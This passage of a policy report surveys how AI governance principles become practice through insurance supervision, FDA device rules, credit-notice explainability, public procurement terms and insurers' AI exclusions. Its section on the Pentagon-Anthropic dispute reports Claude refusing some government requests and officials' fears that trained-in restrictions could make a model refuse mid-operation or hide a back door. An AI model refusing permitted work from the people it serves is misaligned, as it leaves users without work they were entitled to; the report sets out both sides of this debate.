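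The gap between principle and practice is larger on transparency. Nearly 92% of companies had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's own. Between 57% and 63%, depending on the area of business, had adopted practices for disclosure and appeals. Only 33% to 36% had a process for telling consumers about the company's use of data beyond what federal credit reporting law requires, and 42% to 45% let consumers correct such data.

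The states used their examination powers, so companies had good reason to respond and to tell the truth. Confidentiality probably made them more candid too. But the commissioners asked companies to describe their own work, and a "yes" could mean anything from one test of one model to monthly tests of every model. Humphreys gives no figures for how many tests found bias or what companies did about it. A survey like this is a good way to find out what insurers have not started doing, but it provides little evidence of whether their existing practices work.

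### Medical devices: evidence before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical AI can go on sale. The maker of a new kind of device must provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. For most AI devices, the maker takes an easier route and shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Either way, the maker needs evidence about the product, which a management certificate does not supply.

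In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice. They are not binding, but several are concrete enough for a reviewer to check. Developers should keep training and test data separate, use study participants who resemble the intended patients, and test the device under clinically relevant conditions. They should also measure how well the doctor and the software perform together, since a doctor may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one.

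A model that improves after release creates a difficulty for a system built on approval before sale. Normally, a maker that significantly changes a device has to return to the FDA. Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI two years later. The maker submits three things with its application:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner.
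2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the performance limits and how users will learn about the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

Suppose a plan for software that finds lung nodules requires each new version to detect at least 90% of nodules in a fixed test set, with no more false alarms than before. Without a new application, the maker can release a version that detects 92% with the same number of false alarms, but not one that detects 88%. The maker proposes these limits, as company B did in the proctoring example, but here a supervisor has to accept them before the product changes.

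The public sees much less information about medical AI devices than the FDA does. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier. The summaries of 93 devices included no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Wu and colleagues also trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays and found that performance fell when they moved a model to another hospital, so a test at one site may be a poor guide to performance at another.

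A later review of 692 devices, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), found similar gaps. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report their age. Both studies measure only what was publicly disclosed. The FDA may have received the missing figures in confidential files, but a hospital choosing between two products would not see them.

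### Explainability for a refused borrower and for a doctor

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the specific main reasons or how to get them. The lender may not only say that the applicant's score was too low. A complex model does not produce such reasons by itself, so lenders often calculate them with Shapley values, a method from game theory that the IAIS also describes for insurance.

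The method divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the factors that caused it. Suppose the average is 600 and an applicant with a low income and a missed payment scores 500. If the model knew only about the income, the score would be 570, and if it knew only about the missed payment, 560. The effect of each factor depends on which one the model learns about first, so the method averages both orders:

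- Low income costs 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, an average of 45.
- The missed payment costs 40 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 55.

The two averages add up to the missing 100 points, and the lender names the missed payment first. The applicant can check whether that payment was late, which is a practical use of the OECD's principle that people should be able to challenge an output. But the applicant cannot learn from the notice how much more income would have been enough, or whether the bank lent to similar people from another group. An accurate reason can still hide discrimination, for example if the model penalises a type of income more common among women. The law on reasons also does not entitle the applicant to have a person decide again.

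A helpful explanation can be incomplete. A sample notice in the IAIS paper attributes 40% of the influence on a premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location, which leaves 10% unexplained. Insurers may also withhold details in areas such as fraud detection, where customers could use them to avoid being caught. For very complex systems, the IAIS accepts human oversight or other safeguards instead of an explanation.

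A doctor using a diagnostic device needs to know when to trust it. Its instructions state what it is for and how well it performed in studies, and some products also highlight the part of the image that triggered an alert. Suppose software detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer, it flags 18 patients with cancer and 98 without, so only about 16% of its alerts are correct. A doctor who knows these figures will order another test before starting treatment, even without knowing why the software flagged the scan.

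This version of explainability doesn't include the reasons for an individual result, and it usually doesn't inform the patient. The instructions are for the hospital and its staff, so a patient may never learn that software read the scan. The missing data on age and race matter because average figures can mislead a doctor whose patients differ from those in the studies.

Explainability can also determine whether the FDA reviews software at all. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided that those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption relies on doctors being able to check the software's reasoning in place of an FDA check on its performance, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may not have time.

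### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 the British government set out five general principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked regulators to apply them but chose not to put them in a statute, and said it might later require regulators to take them into account. The fifth principle goes further than many AI frameworks because it covers a person's ability to contest a decision as well as the information needed to do so.

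In early 2024 the UK government asked the main regulators to publish their AI plans by 30 April. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, matched the government's five AI principles to rules it already had, such as the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers and the personal responsibility of senior managers. The Bank of England matched them to its existing rules on the safety of banks and insurers. Its model risk principles for banks took effect in May 2024, two years before American supervisors loosened theirs.

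The two authorities also surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three quarters already used AI. About a third said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it only partly, often because another company had built it. A senior manager can therefore be personally responsible for a system but depend on a supplier to explain it.

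In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities' "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. Britain then had no general AI statute. Its approach is quick and lets each regulator use its own expertise, but the government's principles give regulators no new powers and victims no new rights. For example, a regulator that had no rule on contesting automated decisions before 2023 did not get one from the principles.

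### Who falls between the sectors

Supporters of sector rules argue that such rules preserve more of a principle because they specify a harm and who suffers it. Evidence from insurance and medicine partly supports this. The IAIS can identify overcharging of loyal customers because its members know how insurers set prices, and the FDA can ask how many tumours a device misses. A committee writing rules for every industry would struggle to be this precise.

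Bank model guidance is also a sector rule, but the harm it addresses is financial loss, mainly to the bank. A separate statute on credit discrimination protects borrowers. The principles a sector preserves therefore depend on whom its laws were meant to protect, and a supervisor that interprets old law will tend to keep the gaps in it.

Gaps also appear when one person's problem crosses several sectors. Suppose software finds a possible tumour and the patient's doctor asks the health insurer to approve a further scan. The FDA reviews the software that found the tumour, but not the insurer's software. State insurance regulators can examine the insurer's software. In their survey, 52 companies mentioned AI for approving such requests in individual plans, and nine mentioned it for denying them. Even if an insurer automates only approvals, the remaining patients must wait for a human decision,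 and a biased program could make one group wait more often.

If a patient's employer pays for treatment itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan, federal law largely exempts the plan from state insurance rules. Most Americans with health coverage through their jobs are in such plans. The commissioners' survey did not include these plans, so even its best figures don't directly measure how AI affects the patients in them.

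Some uses of AI have no strong sector supervisor. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that recruitment and much of the public sector had patchy oversight. Exam proctoring is another example, since education has no equivalent of the FDA to test the software before universities buy it. A general law such as the EU AI Act can bring hiring and proctoring under supervision, but someone with expertise like the FDA's would still have to decide when the software is good enough.

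## Contracts and court cases: what governments require when they buy AI

Even without a regulator, a public university buying exam-proctoring software can set a maximum error rate and refuse any product that exceeds it. Tenders and contracts show exactly what a buyer asked for, but rarely whether the supplier delivered it, because test results and complaints usually stay between the two parties unless a dispute reaches court.

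### How a principle becomes a condition of sale

Suppose a university wants proctoring software that treats students fairly, and can choose between companies A and B from the earlier example, with their limits of 2% and 10% for any one skin-tone group. Fairness can enter the purchase at five points:

1. Eligibility rule. The university decides who may bid, for instance only companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A and B both qualify.
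2. Specification. The software must fail to detect no more than 2% of students in any skin-tone group. B drops out.
3. Contract clause. A promises to stay within the limit for as long as the contract runs, including after updates.
4. Audit right. The university may inspect A's test records and run tests of its own.
5. Remedy. If the rate rises to 5%, the university can demand a repair within 30 days, withhold payment and finally end the contract.

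Without the audit right, the university would learn of a higher failure rate only if students complained, and without the remedy it could do little about the problem. Even a complete contract mainly protects the university rather than its students. A student whose exam the software interrupted did not sign the contract and usually cannot enforce it, though the university can require the contract to provide something for such students, like a new exam.

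Governments can change their purchasing rules faster than legislatures pass laws. The US Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies spend money, issued a memorandum on "unbiased" AI on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. By contrast, the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the Act's rules for exam software don't start until December 2027.

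The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy from, tried to move even faster. In March 2026 it published a draft AI clause as part of a routine contract update, without formal rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). GSA could have added the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It then postponed the clause to a later update and gave suppliers more time to comment (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). A revised version was still a proposal in July.

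Purchasing rules don't apply to a landlord who screens tenants with AI, or to a supplier with no public customers. They also don't cover systems that an agency builds itself, or subcontractors if the main supplier doesn't pass the contract terms on to them.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that federal departments build as well as those they buy. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that determines how much care a system needs. The duties fall on the department, which must pass them on to its suppliers by contract. It must also keep the right to access and test any proprietary software it uses.

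The first version had about 60 questions, such as who collected the training data and whether the system can override human decisions, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. A later version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, also gives each question a weight. The calculation works like this:

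1. The answers on risk add up to a raw impact score.
2. The answers on safeguards, such as audit trails, ways to appeal and privacy protection, add up to a mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. The tool expresses the result as a share of the maximum raw score. Up to 25% is level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

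| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As level III |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff sort employment insurance work lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The safeguards earned no deduction, so the final score is also 30. The system is at level I, the lowest, where the department needs no peer review, gender-based analysis or public notice. More safeguards would have lowered the score to 25.5 but left the department's duties the same.

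The deduction matters much more near a boundary between levels. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has a raw score of 56% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. If its safeguards score 79% of the available points, it stays at level III and a person must make each final decision. If one more documented safeguard brings them to 80%, the system's score falls to 47.6% and it moves to level II, where it may refuse claims on its own.

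A department may not bother with safeguards if it gains nothing from them, which is a reason to reward them. But the department answers the questions about its own system, and the deduction depends on total points, so good privacy protection could partly offset a weak appeals process, although it does nothing for someone whose claim the system wrongly refused.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* examines how the tool has changed since its introduction. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it draws on interviews with two of the Treasury Board officials who oversee the tool and an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to find out how software affects his clients' cases. The lawyer's account is a good sign because it means that people outside government use the assessments. However, three interviews can't establish how many departments comply.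 That would require comparing a list of every automated system in use with the assessments that departments have published.

### The EU's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can copy ready-made AI clauses into their contracts. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the first set in September 2023 and updated it in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The clauses are voluntary, and according to the disclaimer in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), they do not reflect the Commission's official position and whoever uses them carries full responsibility.

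The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement have a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other systems. Even the light version requires suppliers to address risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that private companies can use the clauses too.

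The clauses can fill some of the gap left by the delay to the AI Act. A city that buys a hiring tool in early 2027 can use its contract to require the supplier to meet the high-risk rules months before the law does. It can also use the light version of the clauses for software that the Act hardly regulates.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement, is more critical. He warns in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that because the clauses copy the Act's requirements, they will act as a "conveyor belt" for its shortcomings. For example, a city that copies the Act's "appropriate level" of robustness into a contract has no number to enforce. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds that the accompanying commentary offers little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. Small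 towns, unlike large ministries, probably can't hire lawyers and engineers to do that.

### How the meaning of "bias" changed in Washington

American federal agencies have less choice, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them what to require. Under President Biden, OMB told agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination when AI could affect people's rights, and in October 2024 it issued rules on buying AI. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced these policies with two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The White House (2025) said they would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them.

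In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB's director, Russell Vought, turned it into purchasing rules with M-26-04, the memorandum of December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, refers to the order's aim of keeping "harmful ideological biases or social agendas" out of the large language models that agencies buy. The order has two principles:

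- Truth-seeking: a model should give accurate answers.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should not favour a political view.

The order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the agendas to keep out of AI models, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. The new rules treat a model as biased if it has a political slant, whereas the earlier rules mainly applied the term to systems that treated some groups of people worse than others.

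A model can easily pass a test for political neutrality and fail one for discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose an agency uses a language model to rank job applications. If the model gives balanced answers about taxes and abortion but ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower, it discriminates, though it may well be neutral in the sense of M-26-04. Another model might rank applicants fairly but lecture staff about politics. Taxpayers have good reason to object to both. Discrimination law still applies to the first model, but M-26-04 does not direct the agency to check for discrimination.

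The contract mechanism hardly changed. The White House still sets a principle, OMB turns it into instructions, and agencies write those into contracts. In May 2026, for example, the Department of Energy (2026) issued purchasing guidance that requires its staff to enforce the two principles. According to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, compliance is material to a supplier's eligibility and payment, and agencies can end a contract over a breach. Materiality matters because a company that knowingly makes a material false statement to get paid by the government can be liable for fraud.

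| | EU model clauses | US rules under M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Must public buyers use them? | No | Yes, for large language models |
| Source of the duties | Mostly the AI Act | An executive order |
| Meaning of "bias" | Mainly flaws in data that can harm people or lead to discrimination | Mainly a political slant in a model's answers |
| Supplier's evidence | Technical documentation and logs | Documents about the model, but not its weights |

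How strictly agencies will check is less clear. CDO Magazine's *OMB Issues New Guidance to Enforce “Unbiased” AI Across Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that agencies may ask for "sufficient information" but not for sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. On Abbott and colleagues' model, an agency that relies on the supplier's evaluation can expect more lenient findings than its own checks would produce. It would also need to know which questions the supplier asked its model, because a supplier could choose topics on which the model is already balanced.

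The March version of GSA's draft clause covered more than political bias. It would have required suppliers to disclose the AI they used in their work, and it defined "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. It would also have overridden a supplier's own terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The June version covers only language models that process government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also protects trade secrets and gives a supplier notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) still expected substantial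 obligations for contractors if GSA adopts the June version.

### When AI arrives without a tender

Most of these tools depend on a public body knowing that it is buying AI and being able to set terms before it signs, which American cities often can't do. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven local governments about how AI reaches their offices. Most often it came without a formal acquisition process, such as a competitive tender, so reforms to tenders don't affect most of the AI that cities acquire.

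A government body can acquire AI without a tender if the purchase is small enough, the company offers a free trial, or the AI comes with an update to existing software. Suppose a police department has used the same records software for eight years, and the supplier adds a feature that drafts reports from officers' notes. The contract has no terms covering AI because nobody expected any. The department can switch the feature off, if the software allows it, but it may have no right to see how often the drafts contain errors.

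The employees also said some suppliers did not cooperate when staff tried to understand and reduce a system's harms. This is a bigger problem once a city depends on the product, because it can no longer switch to another bidder. Purchasing practices varied a lot among the seven governments, so a reform that works in one city may fail in another. Because the study covers so few cities, it is better evidence of how AI bypasses the rules than of how often this happens nationwide.

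One remedy would be a clause in every software contract, whether or not the product uses AI, requiring the supplier to notify the city and get its consent before turning on an AI feature. The city could then decide whether to accept AI features added in updates, but the clause wouldn't cover free tools that employees sign up for themselves.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic wanted a restriction in its contract to supply the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), and the department wanted it out. The court files from the dispute include emails and draft terms that would normally stay confidential.

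US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a later dispute over the terms of use. In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military customers and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

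Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the department formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

The government's case was about control. Hegseth said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Officials also argued that the department couldn't trust a model whose maker had trained restrictions into it and become publicly hostile. They cited an Anthropic executive's comment about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

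Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions, but that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic also said it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department was running it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier.

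The two courts came to opposite results, partly because the statutes differ.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose it? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
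| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have come first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The district court found that the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also thought the government's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law for essential industries to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and a day after the designation an official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and nothing in the record suggested malice.

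In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges gave more weight to what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. The company admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped Claude from performing tasks government users requested. The argument over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing and saw no evidence of malice.

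Both courts could be right about the facts, since a company may be unable to change a deployed model and still have trained it to refuse certain tasks. They disagree about whether such refusals are the kind of risk Congress had in mind. Anthropic had put its two restrictions in the contract, whereas a saboteur hides what the product will do. But a refusal in the middle of an operation is a problem for the commander whatever the maker's motives, and no one can list in advance everything a language model will refuse.

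The government has a good argument for its "any lawful use" term. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a military with ten suppliers can't easily work with ten sets of forbidden uses. However, the term makes the contract only as protective as the law. If the law allows an agency to buy Americans' location records and use AI to combine them, so does the contract. The contract then has no separate term for the principle that people should keep control over AI, or that AI should respect privacy, which this report classifies as an omission.

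The California court said the department was free to buy from another company without calling Anthropic a security risk. Applying that label went much further than ending a contract, because it also kept other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Some contractors could decide not to propose limits at all.

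GSA's draft clause, published a week after Trump's order, would have extended the same idea to civilian agencies by giving the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA removed that licence in June.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the petition was still pending and Anthropic was still excluded from the department's supply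 chain.

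## Policy wordings and filings: what insurers cover and exclude

Government buyers often require suppliers to carry liability insurance, so an insurer's terms can affect who wins a public contract. The broker Gallagher warns builders in *What construction companies should know* that a new exclusion for generative AI could affect whether they comply with their contracts and qualify for public tenders.

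American insurers file many of their policy wordings with state regulators, who also supervise insurers' own use of AI. The filings contain the exact terms. But a filing only allows an insurer to use a form, and it doesn't show how many customers' policies include that form or which claims the insurer refuses.

### How an insurer sets rules

Suppose a retailer wants cover for a chatbot that answers customers and approves refunds. The insurer can influence how the retailer runs it in six ways:

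- Underwriting questions. Before offering a policy, the insurer asks who checks the chatbot's answers.
- Conditions of cover. The retailer must keep logs of every conversation.
- Price. The premium is lower if staff approve large refunds.
- Limits. The insurer pays at most $1 million for AI claims, after the retailer has paid the first $50,000.
- Exclusions. The policy doesn't cover defamation by the chatbot at all.
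- Refusal of claims. The retailer wrote on its application that staff approve large refunds, but nobody did, so the insurer refuses to pay.

A large customer can often negotiate these terms. Dubose and Van Houten (2026) note in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* that success depends partly on how important the customer is to the insurer, so a small business will probably get the standard wording. Insurers can also narrow cover without adding an obvious exclusion, for instance by changing a definition. Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that a company may only find out when it makes a claim.

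### Verisk's three exclusions

Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk. The forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. This section calls them Verisk's forms because the office shares its initials with ISO, the unrelated international body behind ISO/IEC 42001.

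Until recently, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for losses involving AI as they would any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional endorsements that let insurers exclude generative AI from liability policies.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
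| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, for goods sold and jobs finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Verisk took this from definitions by government sources and the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' body, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition clearly includes a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it includes proctoring software that only flags a student as absent. An insurer could call the flag a "response", while the software's maker could argue that the software isn't generative.

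The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, even if AI played only a small part in the work. A contractor who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project, as Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Verisk's descriptions of the forms include no exception for work that a person has checked, so a contractor may get no better cover by having an engineer review every AI estimate.

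Courts may read the exclusions more narrowly. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written by lawyers who act for policyholders, points out that courts generally interpret exclusions against the insurer. If any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer usually has to defend all of it. A judge may also reject an exclusion so broad that it removes the cover the customer paid for. But these arguments are untested for AI, because there was no leading case on AI exclusions as of July 2026, according to Carrier Management.

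### What the filings reveal about adoption

Insurers began filing Verisk's generative AI exclusions soon after it published them in July 2025. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed Verisk's forms or their own versions by April 2026. It also reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, with 2,369 already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one record.

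That headline overstates what the data show, because they count records in state files, not policies. If each record stands for one form in one state, an insurer that files a single form in 49 states and Washington, D.C. creates 50 records, and 82 such forms would produce the whole count. The count also leaves out insurers that don't have to file their forms, so it can understate the number of exclusions.

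Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings between January and late April 2026, according to an analysis by the data firm Insuraviews reported in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company has used up its ordinary cover. Regulators had approved over 41% and rejected less than 1%. When they objected, it was often because the wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI.

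Insurers have prepared to exclude generative AI, but nobody has published how often they do. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might use only for risky customers. A vice president who helped write Verisk's exclusions told Carrier Management that the company doesn't know how many insurers use them. A founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September 2026.

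### Broader exclusions and the OECD's definition

W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes much further than Verisk's. Berkley wrote it for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the managers of employee benefit plans. The wording, reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, excludes claims arising from any use of AI "by any person or entity", so a company could lose cover because it failed to notice that someone else had used AI.

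Berkley uses the OECD's definition of AI almost word for word, with an added phrase about synthetic content, to identify losses it won't pay for. The OECD wrote the definition to identify systems that should respect people's rights. Berkley's version covers predictions and decisions as well as generated text, so it could include software that companies have used for years.

The exclusion also affects the OECD's principle of accountability. It applies to claims over "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence", violations of AI law, and regulators' demands that a company assess the risks of its AI. The insurer doesn't pay if shareholders sue directors for having no AI policy, or if they sue over the AI even though the directors had a good policy.

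Such exclusions matter more for fairness than Verisk's do. Someone who sues over a biased hiring tool usually makes an employment claim, which a general liability policy typically doesn't cover. Fenwick reports that broad AI exclusions have also appeared in employment practices policies, which would normally cover such a claim. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises policyholders to ask for exceptions for incidental use of AI when they renew.

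Verisk argues that without exclusions, an insurer might refuse a customer altogether because of one uncertain risk. This is plausible for a small builder who uses AI to write emails, but less convincing for a company that uses AI in most of its work, because an exclusion might remove much of the cover it wanted. Nick Studer of the broker Marsh expects it to be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of many ordinary losses, as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

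### Policies that cover AI

Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. Munich Re and the start-up Armilla offer AI policies, and Cowbell launched one in November 2026 for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Testudo's policy covers errors in AI output, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of data.

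Testudo sells to companies that use other firms' generative AI, and at launch it didn't plan to insure those that develop or modify the models. It also promised that customers wouldn't face "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to buy but gives Testudo less chance to change how customers use AI. It does send brokers reports on how exposed their clients are.

The new policies don't yet cover everything that other insurers exclude. Trades Coverage found no standalone AI policy for contractors from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed by the state and subject to its rules on policy forms. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when Verisk excluded cyber losses from general liability policies.

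### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, provides the clearest link between a named standard and AI cover. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, together with audits and liability insurance. Its co-founder, Rune Kvist, compared this in Fortune (2025) to independent crash tests for cars. The magazine also cites UL, a laboratory with roots in the insurance industry that tests electric appliances.

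AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. For example, a company must keep logs of what its agent does and tell people when they are talking to AI. An auditor checks the company's evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. The quarterly tests improve on ISO/IEC 42001, which certifies an organisation without testing its products.

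The standard has weaknesses too. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which product to certify and with which tools. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, some of the controls meant to prevent harm to society call for a company to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in this area.

AIUC also has roles that can conflict, because it writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the AI agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to paying companies before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified AI agents caused losses. But according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns a commission as an agent for a licensed insurer, which issues the policy and pays the claims.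 AIUC would still suffer if that insurer ended the partnership over bad results, but less directly than its founders suggest.

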